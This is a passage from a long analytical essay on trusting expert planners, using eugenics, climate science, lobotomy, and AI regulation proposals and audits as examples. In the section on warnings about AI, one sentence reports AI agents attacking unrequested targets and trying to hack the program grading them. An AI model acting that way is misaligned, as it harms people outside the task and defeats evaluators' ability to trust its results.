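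The physicist Richard Muller, one of the dissenters, distrusted the existing temperature records, and in 2010 he founded a group called Berkeley Earth to test them by constructing a new one. Some of the money came from a foundation of Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who had funded opponents of climate policy. By 2012 Muller had concluded that the warming was real and that people had caused almost all of it.

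Crichton's charge that scientists were suppressing debate is harder to test. His evidence was that many outspoken critics were retired professors, who no longer needed grants. Sandalow (2005), in *Michael Crichton and Global Warming*, replied that such a serious charge needed more than an assertion in a novel. Fear of losing grants could explain this pattern, but so could older scientists not accepting a change of opinion in their field. Researchers also did not always tell the government what it wanted to hear. In 2001 President George W. Bush's administration, which had just rejected the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy answered that human activities had likely caused most of the recent warming.

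Crichton's other historical example undermines his case. Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics when scientists elsewhere were accepting it. Stalin backed him, hundreds of his critics were shot or sent to prison camps, and in 1948 the state banned genetics. This disaster for science happened because a politician overruled the scientific consensus. The episode is a better argument against letting one side of a scientific dispute punish the other than against trusting scientific consensus.

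Crichton also did too little to separate a finding from the policies people base on it. Even if Goddard had been right that a single gene caused feeble-mindedness, Virginia would have had no right to sterilize Carrie Buck. Similarly, someone can accept that people are warming the planet and still reject a carbon tax, a ban on petrol cars or a limit on births. Each policy needs its own argument about costs, effects and rights. Sandalow noted that people who thought cutting emissions would be ruinous had seldom checked this belief either.

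### Levy and Peart: making experts answer to the public

The economists David Levy and Sandra Peart offer a more careful version of the argument in *Escape from Democracy* (2017). They argue that experts care about money, reputation and their favourite theories as much as other people do, and they reject the usual picture in which the public chooses a goal and impartial experts find the best way to reach it. Some of this bias is innocent. For example, an economist who likes a client may try ten statistical models and report only the one that helps the client most.

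Eugenics is one of Levy and Peart's main examples because its experts took over choosing the goal as well as the means. They presented improving heredity as something that science required, so the public seemed to have nothing left to decide. Levy and Peart want the public to discuss experts' proposals before anyone acts on them. Experts would have to disclose their interests and enough of their work for others to see what they had left out.

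Events in Britain and Oregon give some support to the idea that open discussion protects people from harmful policies. The British sterilization bill of 1931 failed after doctors, Labour members and the Church had all attacked it. In Oregon, voters rejected a sterilization law that their legislature had passed. But the Swedish parliament discussed its sterilization laws openly and passed them with support from nearly every party. Discussion offers poor protection if the people who will suffer from a policy take no part in the discussion.

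Public discussion can also spread mistakes. *State of Fear* brought the misleading 300 per cent figure to a mass audience and helped its author win a hearing in the Senate. Alan Miller, who reviewed the novel for *Issues in Science and Technology*, feared that celebrity was replacing expertise. Sandalow complained that newspapers gave about as much space to a small minority of sceptics as to the scientists they disagreed with.

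Levy and Peart could answer that open discussion also let Hansen and Schmidt expose the missing curves. That is true, but many readers of the novel will never have seen the correction. Discussion is most useful for choosing goals, on which a farmer or a patient may know as much as a professor, but it is a poor way to settle a measurement, and a vote can't settle one.

### Koppl: breaking up monopolies on advice

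In *Expert Failure* (2018), the economist Roger Koppl focuses more on competition than on discussion. He defines an expert as anyone paid to give an opinion, and argues that failure is most likely when one group of experts has a monopoly and also makes the decision.

| | Experts have a monopoly | Experts compete |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts decide for other people** | Greatest risk of failure | Intermediate risk |
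| **Other people decide after hearing the experts** | Intermediate risk | Least risk of failure |

At the Lynchburg Colony, Priddy diagnosed the patients, his own board decided their cases, and nobody paid for a second opinion. A couple choosing an embryo are better placed because they decide for themselves and can consult more than one company.

Much of Koppl's work is about forensic science. A police laboratory is often the only one to examine the evidence in a criminal case, and its staff may know which result the police expect. Koppl proposes sending some samples to other laboratories as a check, and giving poor defendants vouchers to hire their own experts. Carrie Buck had no medical witness of her own, and such a voucher might have paid for one.

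Crichton wanted something similar for environmental research. He suggested that several teams study each important question, that scientists not know who was funding them, and that journals publish their reviewers' reports. Miller replied that Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment to give it neutral advice, and that many of the politicians now praising the novel had voted to abolish the office in 1995. Still, Crichton's suggestion was sensible, and Muller's project shows what can happen when a rival team checks a disputed result.

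Competition among experts fails if customers reward those who tell them what they want to hear. Companies that sell embryo screening compete with one another, but none gains by telling parents that the test is hardly worth the price. Rivals may also share mistakes, as American and German eugenicists did. Koppl's remedy therefore requires rivals with different interests and, if possible, different data.

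### Doubting a claim and limiting power

The history of eugenics is a reason to doubt a scientific claim that has the same weaknesses. The claim's central category may lack a clear definition, or most of its evidence may come from people committed to the cause. Its supporters may keep using data after critics have exposed the faults, or promise results that nobody alive will be able to check. Outsiders can ask about these weaknesses without special training, though they may need some to judge the answers. By 2004 climate science had dealt with these problems much better than eugenics ever did. Forecasts of warming's local effects deserve more caution than the global trend because they are harder to test.

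The case for limiting experts' power holds even when their science is sound. It applies whenever officials can impose something on people who cannot refuse, especially if it is hard to undo. Suppose a government accepts every figure from Forster and colleagues and decides to move a fishing village before the sea floods it. The sea-level forecast may be excellent, but the officials may know as little about how the villagers make a living as Tanzania's planners knew about farming. The villagers would still need a right of appeal and an adviser the officials had not chosen.

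## Arguments about artificial intelligence

The companies that build artificial intelligence sell it, warn that it could cause a catastrophe, and propose rules for controlling it. People who distrust planners because of eugenics might ask where these companies' aims came from, whether to believe their warnings, and who should check developers and regulators.

Writers on AI companies' aims often cite eugenics. People who argue about warnings over AI and rules for it rely mostly on economics, engineering and the history of other technologies, so readers have to apply the lessons of eugenics themselves.

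### Does the pursuit of AGI descend from eugenics?

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on why so many researchers want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. According to the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the values behind this goal are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

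Gebru and Torres call these values the TESCREAL bundle, after the initials of seven movements. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* explains the movements to outsiders. Transhumanists want technology to give people new abilities and much longer lives. Extropians and cosmists hope that humans will settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series called "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas", according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Frederick Osborn of the American Eugenics Society had predicted in 1968 that eugenics would succeed under another name.

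Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes their evidence:

- **Ancestry.** Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other six movements are closely connected to it.
- **Attitudes.** Leading figures have made discriminatory remarks, put great emphasis on IQ, or supported Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence many critics call racist.
- **Beliefs about the future.** Like some religions, the movements expect either paradise or doom.
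- **Money.** Billionaires who share at least some of these beliefs have given tens of billions of dollars to the movements and their projects.

Because of the attitudes they found, Gebru and Torres also doubt assurances that the new movements have left the old prejudices behind. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, for example, has insisted that his vision of human enhancement is not based on race.

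The claim of descent from eugenics is strongest for transhumanism itself. Julian Huxley, a British biologist who had supported sterilization, popularized the word in 1957. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-politanism* also connects this kind of futurism with Darwin and early twentieth-century genetics.

The link from transhumanism to AGI is weaker. Globaia's digest of the paper dates the organized transhumanist movement to the late 1980s, but computer scientists had discussed very capable machines long before then. Oldenburg and Papyshev note in *The Stories We Govern By* that John McCarthy argued in 1961 that machines would eventually solve the most complex problems, and that I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" a few years later. Transhumanists later made these ideas more popular, and some funded research, but the goal of AGI did not come from them alone.

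Tracing the idea of AGI back to eugenics would not settle whether building AGI is wrong. Ideas can outlast the purposes of the people who thought of them. Galton, a eugenicist, devised the statistical idea of correlation, and the methods of Fisher, also a eugenicist, helped Lionel Penrose argue against eugenics. An idea's origin is still a reason to look for the original mistakes, such as a habit of ranking people by IQ. If critics found that habit, they would still have to show that it affects what AI companies build or whom they harm.

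Gebru and Torres make one argument that does not depend on the history of eugenics. They argue that engineers can test a system with a defined job, such as reading X-rays, but not one that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list all its uses in advance. They therefore recommend building systems with limited, well-defined purposes. Developers can answer that they test general systems for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. These tests are useful, but passing them does not show that a system is safe in uses nobody thought to test.

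Other critics have applied the thesis more broadly. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes a claim that all concern about "alignment", the effort to make AI do what people intend, is rooted in eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that fear of an apocalypse drives these movements to build AGI first rather than deterring them from building it. It also argues that the humanity they hope to save does not really include Black and other marginalized people.

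The point about building powerful AI first has some support from the companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, says authoritarian states must not build it first. But people can hold this view because they fear dictatorships, whether or not they want to improve the human species.

### Torres's "digital eugenics"

*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, July 2025) focuses more on what people in the industry want now. Torres writes that earlier eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate others, whereas some transhumanists want a new species to take over. Torres uses the term "digital eugenics" for plans to do away with biology altogether, either by copying human minds into computers or by building independent AI systems to replace people.

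The article opens with an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel was asked whether the human race should survive and hesitated for a long time before saying yes. Thiel wants technology to transform the body, but he said he would rather keep his own than become a computer program. He is therefore a poor example of digital eugenics, as Torres partly acknowledges.

Torres gives better examples. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, said he had met many people in AI who thought it "would be good to wipe out people", and that some of them considered it unethical to have human babies. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind".

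These examples show that such views exist, but one man's acquaintances and one symposium can't support Torres's claim that the idea is "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley. A survey of people who work for AI companies would be better evidence.

Torres also argues that copying a mind would not save the person. A computer could run two copies of you and then delete one. If each copy were you, you would be both alive and dead, which is a contradiction. On this view, someone who gave up their body to be uploaded would die, and a company's promise of immortality would be false.

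"Eugenics" may not be the right word for a plan to replace humanity with software. Eugenicists tried to improve human heredity by influencing who had children. Replacing humanity would be worse than nearly any eugenic law, but people can object to it without knowing the history of eugenics.

### Replies to Gebru and Torres

Brennan accepts that the TESCREAL label is useful for describing assumptions common in Silicon Valley. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both believe that AI will largely determine the future. They are like Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

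Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as accepting them all. For instance, an effective altruist may worry about AI without being a transhumanist. Brennan also thinks that Torres relies too much on philosophers' strange thought experiments and offers little evidence that anyone acts on them.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison of three texts supports Brennan's point about disagreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to strictly limit AI or stop its development. Andreessen treats regulation as an enemy of progress in his manifesto. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute wants communities to be able to refuse harmful technology. Yudkowsky's institute is closer to Gebru's than to Andreessen on whether anyone should be free to build more powerful AI.

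Brennan thinks the real dispute between Torres and longtermists is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years. Tracing the origins of these opinions will not settle which is correct.

### Are warnings about AI like Ehrlich's forecast?

Critics of people who warn about AI can argue from history that the public should distrust the next group of experts who predict a catastrophe and ask for strong controls. In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Paul Ehrlich's forecast is a precedent for this charge, because the famines he predicted did not come, but governments sterilized millions of people.

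Ehrlich's error about food is not evidence that AI is safe. Climate scientists also warned of serious harm and asked for expensive policies, and the world has warmed about as much as they expected. Worried experts can be right or wrong, so judging the risks of AI requires evidence about AI itself.

*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes two recent developments that changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. AI systems had begun to help build better AI systems, including at Anthropic. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a large group of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, then tried to hack the program grading them. The incident shows that AI systems can cause unintended harm, but not that they will permanently escape human control.

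Ehrlich's example is more useful for judging remedies. Lawmakers can repeal a rule that makes a company wait before using a new AI model, but they could not undo the sterilizations he proposed. The most worrying proposal in this respect is an international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing AI, even if they had nuclear weapons. Torres criticizes Yudkowsky for it. Nobody could undo the deaths from such a strike, and the people killed would have had no say in the forecast used to justify it.

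Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan doubts that anyone could enforce it without the threat of force. That objection is a fair challenge to Torres, but it does not make the treaty any safer, so both sides need to explain how they would enforce a ban and what would happen if the forecast behind it were wrong.

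Delay can also cause deaths. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay would leave many patients untreated. But this is also a confident forecast from an expert with a stake in the outcome, so people who distrust Ehrlich for that reason should examine it just as carefully.

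### Asilomar and the Cambridge review board

The best-known case of scientists restraining their own work began in the early 1970s, when biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. They feared the technique might give ordinary bacteria cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. It required only benchtop equipment, and many of the laboratories were in cities.

Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and proposed a way to assess and contain the risks of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, based its June 1976 guidelines on their recommendations.

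*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, treats the research moratorium as a success. University and industry laboratories observed it. The meeting included lawyers, journalists and a Soviet delegation, and research resumed under rules that most scientists accepted.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* gives the scientists less credit. The essay notes that nearly everyone at Asilomar was a life scientist and that the public negotiations came later. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on the research and said, "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake."

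The city then set up a review board of scientists, doctors, officials and other residents. It met in public twice a week throughout the autumn of 1976, and Harvard and MIT scientists had to explain their experiments to people outside their field. The city might ban the research if the board could not agree on rules acceptable to the city council. In February 1977 Cambridge adopted an ordinance stricter than the federal guidelines, with a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

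Unlike eugenicists, who had proposed limits on other people, the scientists at Asilomar were proposing limits on themselves. But an escaped microbe would also have endangered neighbours who had not attended the conference. Cambridge gave those neighbours a way to question the experts and the power to stop them, both of which Carrie Buck had lacked in practice.

Neither account can show that the rules prevented an accident, because the research may have been fairly safe from the start. Both accounts show more clearly that outside scrutiny did not destroy the field, although some developers fear it would destroy the field of AI.

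Asilomar may also be hard to repeat. The NIH could impose its guidelines on the researchers it funded, but companies now do most of the leading work on AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) reports that in 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models in one university's index. Because these companies compete, each has reason to fear that its rivals will ignore a voluntary pause.

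### Other technologies as precedents

Vermeer compares genetic engineering with three other technologies and concludes that the best precedent depends on how AI develops.

| Technology | How people governed it | What happened | Where it might fit AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Treaties, inspections and controls on materials | Only ten countries acquired weapons, though the risk of war remains | Dangerous systems that need costly equipment inspectors can monitor |
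| Internet | The government paid for early research and private groups set standards | Innovation was rapid, but governments had less control | Systems with little risk |
| Encryption | The United States restricted exports of strong products | Companies lost sales and products became less secure | A precedent to treat with caution |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists agreed to pauses and helped write guidelines | Asilomar succeeded, but He Jiankui later edited human embryos | Dangerous systems that many people can build |

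Encryption, which protects messages by putting them into code, is the clearest failure of the four. American security officials worried that foreign enemies would use it, so the government restricted exports of strong encryption, but determined users obtained it anyway. Engineers built deliberately weak versions into international standards so that companies could sell them abroad, and security flaws linked to this practice were still turning up in 2023. Vermeer says officials lost the industry's trust partly because companies felt excluded from the decisions.

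Nuclear controls worked better on uranium and other physical materials than on knowledge. The Issues essay recounts that when American physicists held back papers on nuclear fission, Soviet scientists noticed and concluded that the Americans thought a bomb was possible. After the war, officials used secrecy rules against scientists who criticized them, sometimes denying the scientists' lawyers access to relevant information. For AI, this suggests that governments could monitor large collections of computer chips more easily than they could suppress ideas.

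The essay's other main example, the lie detector, is closer to the history of eugenics. In 1921 John Larson, a police officer and physiology student in California, tried out a machine that continuously recorded a suspect's blood pressure. Judges soon refused to admit such tests as evidence because scientists did not generally accept them. But employers used them anyway, and by 1983 Americans outside the federal government were taking more than a million tests a year for jobs. A failed test, like the label "feeble-minded", could do people serious harm even though nobody had shown that the test was reliable.

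The essay describes the same pattern in facial recognition, a form of AI that police forces already use. Government tests of nearly 200 programs found that almost all worked much better for some groups than others. False matches were a hundred times more common for images of West African men than for images of Eastern European men. Police have wrongly arrested several black men after such matches. These arrests are a stronger reason for outside checks on AI than any historical link between AGI and Galton, because the harm has already happened and the people arrested could not refuse the test.

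The Issues essay concludes that "self-policing is not enough", and that outsiders should review a technology repeatedly as its uses change. Neither the essay nor Vermeer's four cases include eugenics, which would have strengthened this conclusion because the experts' own institutions ran most of the safeguards in Virginia, Sweden and Japan. But a precedent may give little support to the conclusion someone draws from it. Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* uses the space race, in vitro fertilization and the early internet to argue for wider public participation. *Silicon Sovereigns* calls these "curious examples" for that purpose, since private companies now dominate space travel and the internet has made surveillance easier.

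### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for the most advanced AI. It would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. It would also slow the development of the most powerful models and limit how quickly AI could help improve itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block a model's training or release.

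Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", and says of building AI safely that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise to stop is like the one Chesterton mocked, in which reformers said they would never go too far. Amodei may mean it, but a future chief executive could break it, and investors or competitors could make it hard to keep. The law he proposes would partly address this, since the company would no longer be the only judge of when to stop.

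Anthropic has also adopted a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses each new leading model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, ridicules this as far too short. He supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI to a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60 to 90 days. Even a short wait could be useful if evaluators found a serious fault and could extend the wait. Without that power, it would only delay the use of a faulty model by two weeks.

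Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks Dario Amodei's plan relies too little on agreements between countries. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than the United States' lead over China. He favours a pause in AI research while governments negotiate, which Amodei thinks is neither possible nor desirable. They disagree partly about how soon researchers will learn to control very powerful AI, and there is not yet a record of past successes that could settle the question.

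### Outside checks on developers

Ball quotes Amodei conceding the main weakness of Anthropic's own safety reports, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The reports run to hundreds of pages, but a reader cannot tell from their length whether they leave out something important.

Outside evaluators who have the same access as employees could notice such an omission. Amodei writes that Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some of these evaluators, and that a White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry.

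The public would still learn of an omission only if the evaluators were free to publish what they found. Carrie Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, knew the medical case against sterilization but did not make it until after she had lost.

A law could give evaluators access that a company could not withdraw after a bad review. How much the audits in Amodei's plan achieve would depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, what they can see, and what happens when they find a fault. Virginia's sterilization act also required a guardian for each patient, but the Colony, the institution seeking the sterilization, paid the guardian.

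Auditors also need enough time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a proposed federal framework that would require a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline. If developers released twenty models a year and the centre could properly examine only twelve, eight would reach the public without a full evaluation, even though every company had obeyed the rules. The institute suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five leading developers, instead of waiting for a private assessment industry to grow.

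### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation to serve its own interests. VandeHei and Allen quote his complaint that audits and evaluations are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small companies cannot. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue on it, while one with $10 million would spend half.

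Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but they would have to choose a cutoff. In October 2026 Sacks criticized a bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Sacks argued that this limit would eventually include start-ups far behind the leading companies. He has a point, because computing keeps getting cheaper. If its price halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million today would cost about $3 million in ten years. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by raising the limit regularly, but VandeHei and Allen note that smaller models can also be dangerous, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards.

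People who want strong regulation also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026) argues in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that Trump is foolish to reject regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

Amodei's interest in the law is a reason to examine its details, though a rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still protect the public. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei accepted the argument, associated with Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He said it had been a strong reason for caution in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew how best to test for the dangers of AI. The limited-planner argument applies to both regulators and developers, since developers know more about their models but have more to gain from releasing them.

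Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, than on a system of official approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, compares this with Europe, where strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. The history of eugenics offers some support for Sacks's approach. Willie Mallory lost her suit for damages, but it worried Virginia's superintendents enough that they sought legal protection from such claims. An AI law should not give companies similar protection just for completing the required paperwork.

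But lawsuits come after the harm, and victims can sue only if they know who injured them. Many of Virginia's patients did not know that doctors had sterilized them, and someone whom an AI system unfairly rejects for a job may never find out either. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Liability is therefore a useful addition to outside inspection, but a poor substitute for it where the harm is hidden or too large to repair.

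## What the cases share, where they differ, and how much an assurance is worth

Eleven of the programmes have run long enough for people to judge how their promises and safeguards worked out.

| Programme | Promise | Safeguard | Who controlled the safeguard | Could people refuse? | Could the harm be undone? | How soon did errors show? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 1924 | Careful sterilization of the unfit | Hearing, guardian, appeal | Mostly the asylum that wanted the operation | No | No | After decades, as many patients did not know | 7,000–8,300 sterilizations |
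| Germany, 1933 | Less hereditary illness | Special courts, appeals | State doctors and judges | No | No | Within a few years, but doctors kept quiet | About 400,000 sterilizations |
| Sweden, 1934–75 | Mostly voluntary sterilization | Signed consent, Medical Board | Officials who often wanted the operation | Often only at a high price | No | By 1947 | Nearly 63,000 sterilizations, about half voluntary |
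| Japan, 1948–96 | Fewer "inferior descendants" | Consent or a regional board | A ministry with targets to meet | Often not | No | After decades | About 25,000 sterilizations |
| India, 1975–77 | Less poverty | None that worked | Officials with quotas | Often not | Usually not | At once, to the people affected | 8–11 million sterilizations |
| China, 1980–2015 | A temporary limit on births | A planned end after thirty years | The Communist Party | Only at a high price | No | Over years and decades | Disputed effect on births, too few girls |
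| Lobotomy, from 1935 | A simple, safe operation | Doctors' restraint | The doctors who operated | Often not | No | Within months | Up to 100,000 operations |
| Tanzania, 1973–76 | Better farms and services | A promise not to use force | The ruling party | No | Partly | Within a few harvests | At least 5 million people moved, less food, more schooling |
| Singapore, 1984 | A more talented population | Freedom to decline the money | The couple | Yes, by giving up S$10,000 | Not a sterilization | Within a year, at the polls | School scheme dropped, number of sterilizations unclear |
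| Dor Yeshorim, from 1983 | Fewer babies with Tay-Sachs | Secrecy, advice only | The charity | Yes, despite some social pressure | Mostly | Within a few years | No reported cases among its couples |
| Smallpox, 1959–80 | Eradication | Case reports and searches | The WHO and local health workers | Usually | Not always | Within weeks | Eradication |

Germany's killing of patients does not belong in this comparison, because its organizers kept it secret and promised the public nothing.

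### What went with harm

The first eight programmes in the table did grave harm. In all eight, the people running the programme, or their superiors, mostly controlled the safeguard. Many of those affected could not refuse, or faced severe consequences if they did. The harm was usually permanent, except in Tanzania, where villagers could in principle move back, although soldiers had burned many of their houses.

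None of these features is a perfect guide. Dor Yeshorim controls its own safeguards, and smallpox teams vaccinated some people by force. Singapore's government let couples refuse its money, but it still asked them to make a permanent sacrifice based on a weak theory about talent.

An early warning is useful only if the people who receive it have a reason to act on it, or if someone else can stop the scheme. José Sobral Cid saw within months that Moniz's lobotomy patients came back diminished, but Moniz could count a passive patient as a success, and the operation spread for another fifteen years. The leaders of the smallpox campaign had promised to reduce cases to zero, so every outbreak counted against them, and they changed their methods when cases kept appearing.

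Good procedure on paper was also a poor guide to how well people were protected. Germany's sterilization courts were more independent than Virginia's asylum boards, but they approved 94 per cent of the petitions they ruled on.

The two clear successes, smallpox vaccination and Dor Yeshorim, also relied on claims that people had already checked. Virginia's experts relied on doubtful family histories, and Moniz relied on twenty patients. India is a partial exception because sterilization reliably prevents births, but nobody had shown that forcing down the birth rate would relieve poverty.

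These patterns were identified in hindsight, and it is easier to call a safeguard weak when you already know it failed. The features also tend to occur together, because officials who can ignore a refusal usually control the safeguards too. Eleven cases are too few to show which feature matters most.

### Disasters are easier to remember

We also cannot infer from these cases how often such schemes fail. Historians study lobotomy and Tanzania's villages largely because they went badly, and few people write books about schemes that work.

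In *How to 'See' Great Policy Successes*, Compton and 't Hart (2019) find this bias throughout research on government. Two of the best-known books in the field are *Great Planning Disasters* and *Implementation*, which is about a federal jobs programme that achieved little in Oakland, California. Ordinary successes are not news, and opposition parties cannot use them against the government. Yet Compton and 't Hart write that most public programmes "perform not so badly at all", and they name James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* among the works that give the opposite impression.

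Some invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose that governments run 1,000 schemes and 100 of them do grave harm. Historians write about 50 of the harmful schemes and 10 of the other 900. Someone who reads all their books will know of 60 schemes, five-sixths of them harmful, although the true rate is one in ten.

Compton and 't Hart collected policy successes to correct the balance. Their collection includes the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that helped the ozone layer recover, according to The Mandarin's *A field guide to spotting policy successes in the wild*. But we can't calculate a failure rate from a book of successes either. Compton and 't Hart also warn that success depends partly on reputation, which prizes help to build, so they require a successful policy to keep working for a long time. Lobotomy won a Nobel Prize in 1949 and would have failed that requirement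 within a decade.

A reputation for failure can be just as misleading. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), the economist Albert Hirschman recalled studying a 1936 Colombian law meant to turn tenant farmers into owners. Most local accounts said it had done the reverse, because landowners responded by evicting their tenants. Hirschman examined the record and found that the law had achieved several useful things and that its critics had treated it unfairly.

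Failures can also stay out of the history books for decades when nobody listens to the people harmed. Sweden's sterilizations did not become a scandal until 1997, and many of Virginia's patients did not know what doctors had done to them. The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest.

Selection bias is a small problem when judging compulsory sterilization, because historians know of nearly all the laws, and officials did harm every time they used one to operate on an unwilling patient. The problem grows when critics generalize from those laws to embryo screening, or to expert-led reform in general. To find a failure rate for a broad class of schemes, researchers would have to choose the schemes before knowing the results. They could, for example, follow every public health law that one parliament passed in a decade.

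### How much an assurance should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far an assurance should change an estimate of risk, even if the starting figure is a guess. The rule is a theorem about revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30 per cent of some kind of scheme are harmful. Planners give assurances for 95 per cent of the harmful schemes and 99 per cent of the harmless ones. There is also an independent test, which passes 20 per cent of the harmful schemes and 80 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 schemes, the numbers are as follows:

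| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schemes | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Planner gives an assurance | 285 | 693 | 29% |
| Planner gives none | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Scheme passes the test | 60 | 560 | 10% |
| Scheme fails the test | 240 | 140 | 63% |

As a formula, the chance of harm after an assurance is

(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.99) = 0.29.

An assurance hardly changes the estimated risk, because nearly every planner gives one. A refusal would be a bad sign, but planners refuse for only 22 schemes in 1,000. Passing the test lowers the estimated risk by two-thirds, because harmful schemes pass much less often than harmless ones.

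The starting figure matters more for the test than for the assurance:

| Risk at the start | After an assurance | After passing the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 29% | 10% |
| 70% | 69% | 37% |

So a listener who doesn't know how often such schemes fail can still conclude that an assurance of this kind is worth little, but not that a scheme is safe because it has passed.

A test that approves almost everything cannot help much either. Suppose that 30 per cent of the petitions before Germany's sterilization courts were mistaken even by the law's own standards. The courts refused only 6 in every 100. Even if all six refusals were correct, 24 of the 94 approved petitions, or 26 per cent, would still be mistaken. Anyone could see this from the ministry's published totals, without reading the judgments.

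A second, equally reliable test by people with different data and no stake in the result would cut the risk from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. The second group's approval lowers the risk much less if they share the first group's assumptions, as the American eugenicists who praised Germany's law did.

The numbers are invented, so they are not evidence that 30 per cent of real schemes are harmful or that any existing audit is as good as this test. The example also counts all harms alike, from a wasted subsidy to mass sterilization.

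Real assurances differ in value too. Any planner can easily promise to be careful. An offer to pay for any injuries, or to open the records to opponents, is more convincing because a planner who suspected a problem might not make it. But even such an offer is evidence only of what the planner sincerely believes, which may be wrong.

### Merton on unforeseen results

The sociologist Robert Merton examined how this happens in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. The most obvious cause is ignorance. Another is the assumption that a method that worked in one setting will work in another. Song Jian later made this assumption when he applied the mathematics of missile control to Chinese families.

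Merton also described the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want an immediate result so much that they do not consider what else will follow. Virginia's hospital board was in this position in 1923, when the governor told it to cut spending. Other people act because their values seem to require it, whatever the results. Galton hoped that eugenics would spread "like a new religion".

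Finally, a public forecast can make itself false by changing what people do. It is doubtful that Paul Ehrlich's warning of famine helped to prevent one, because plant breeders had begun developing the crops of the Green Revolution long before his book appeared.

More research can reduce ignorance, but it will not help much if the planner would rather not know the answer. Overcoming that reluctance requires a critic with different interests. Merton also pointed out that unforeseen results are not always bad.

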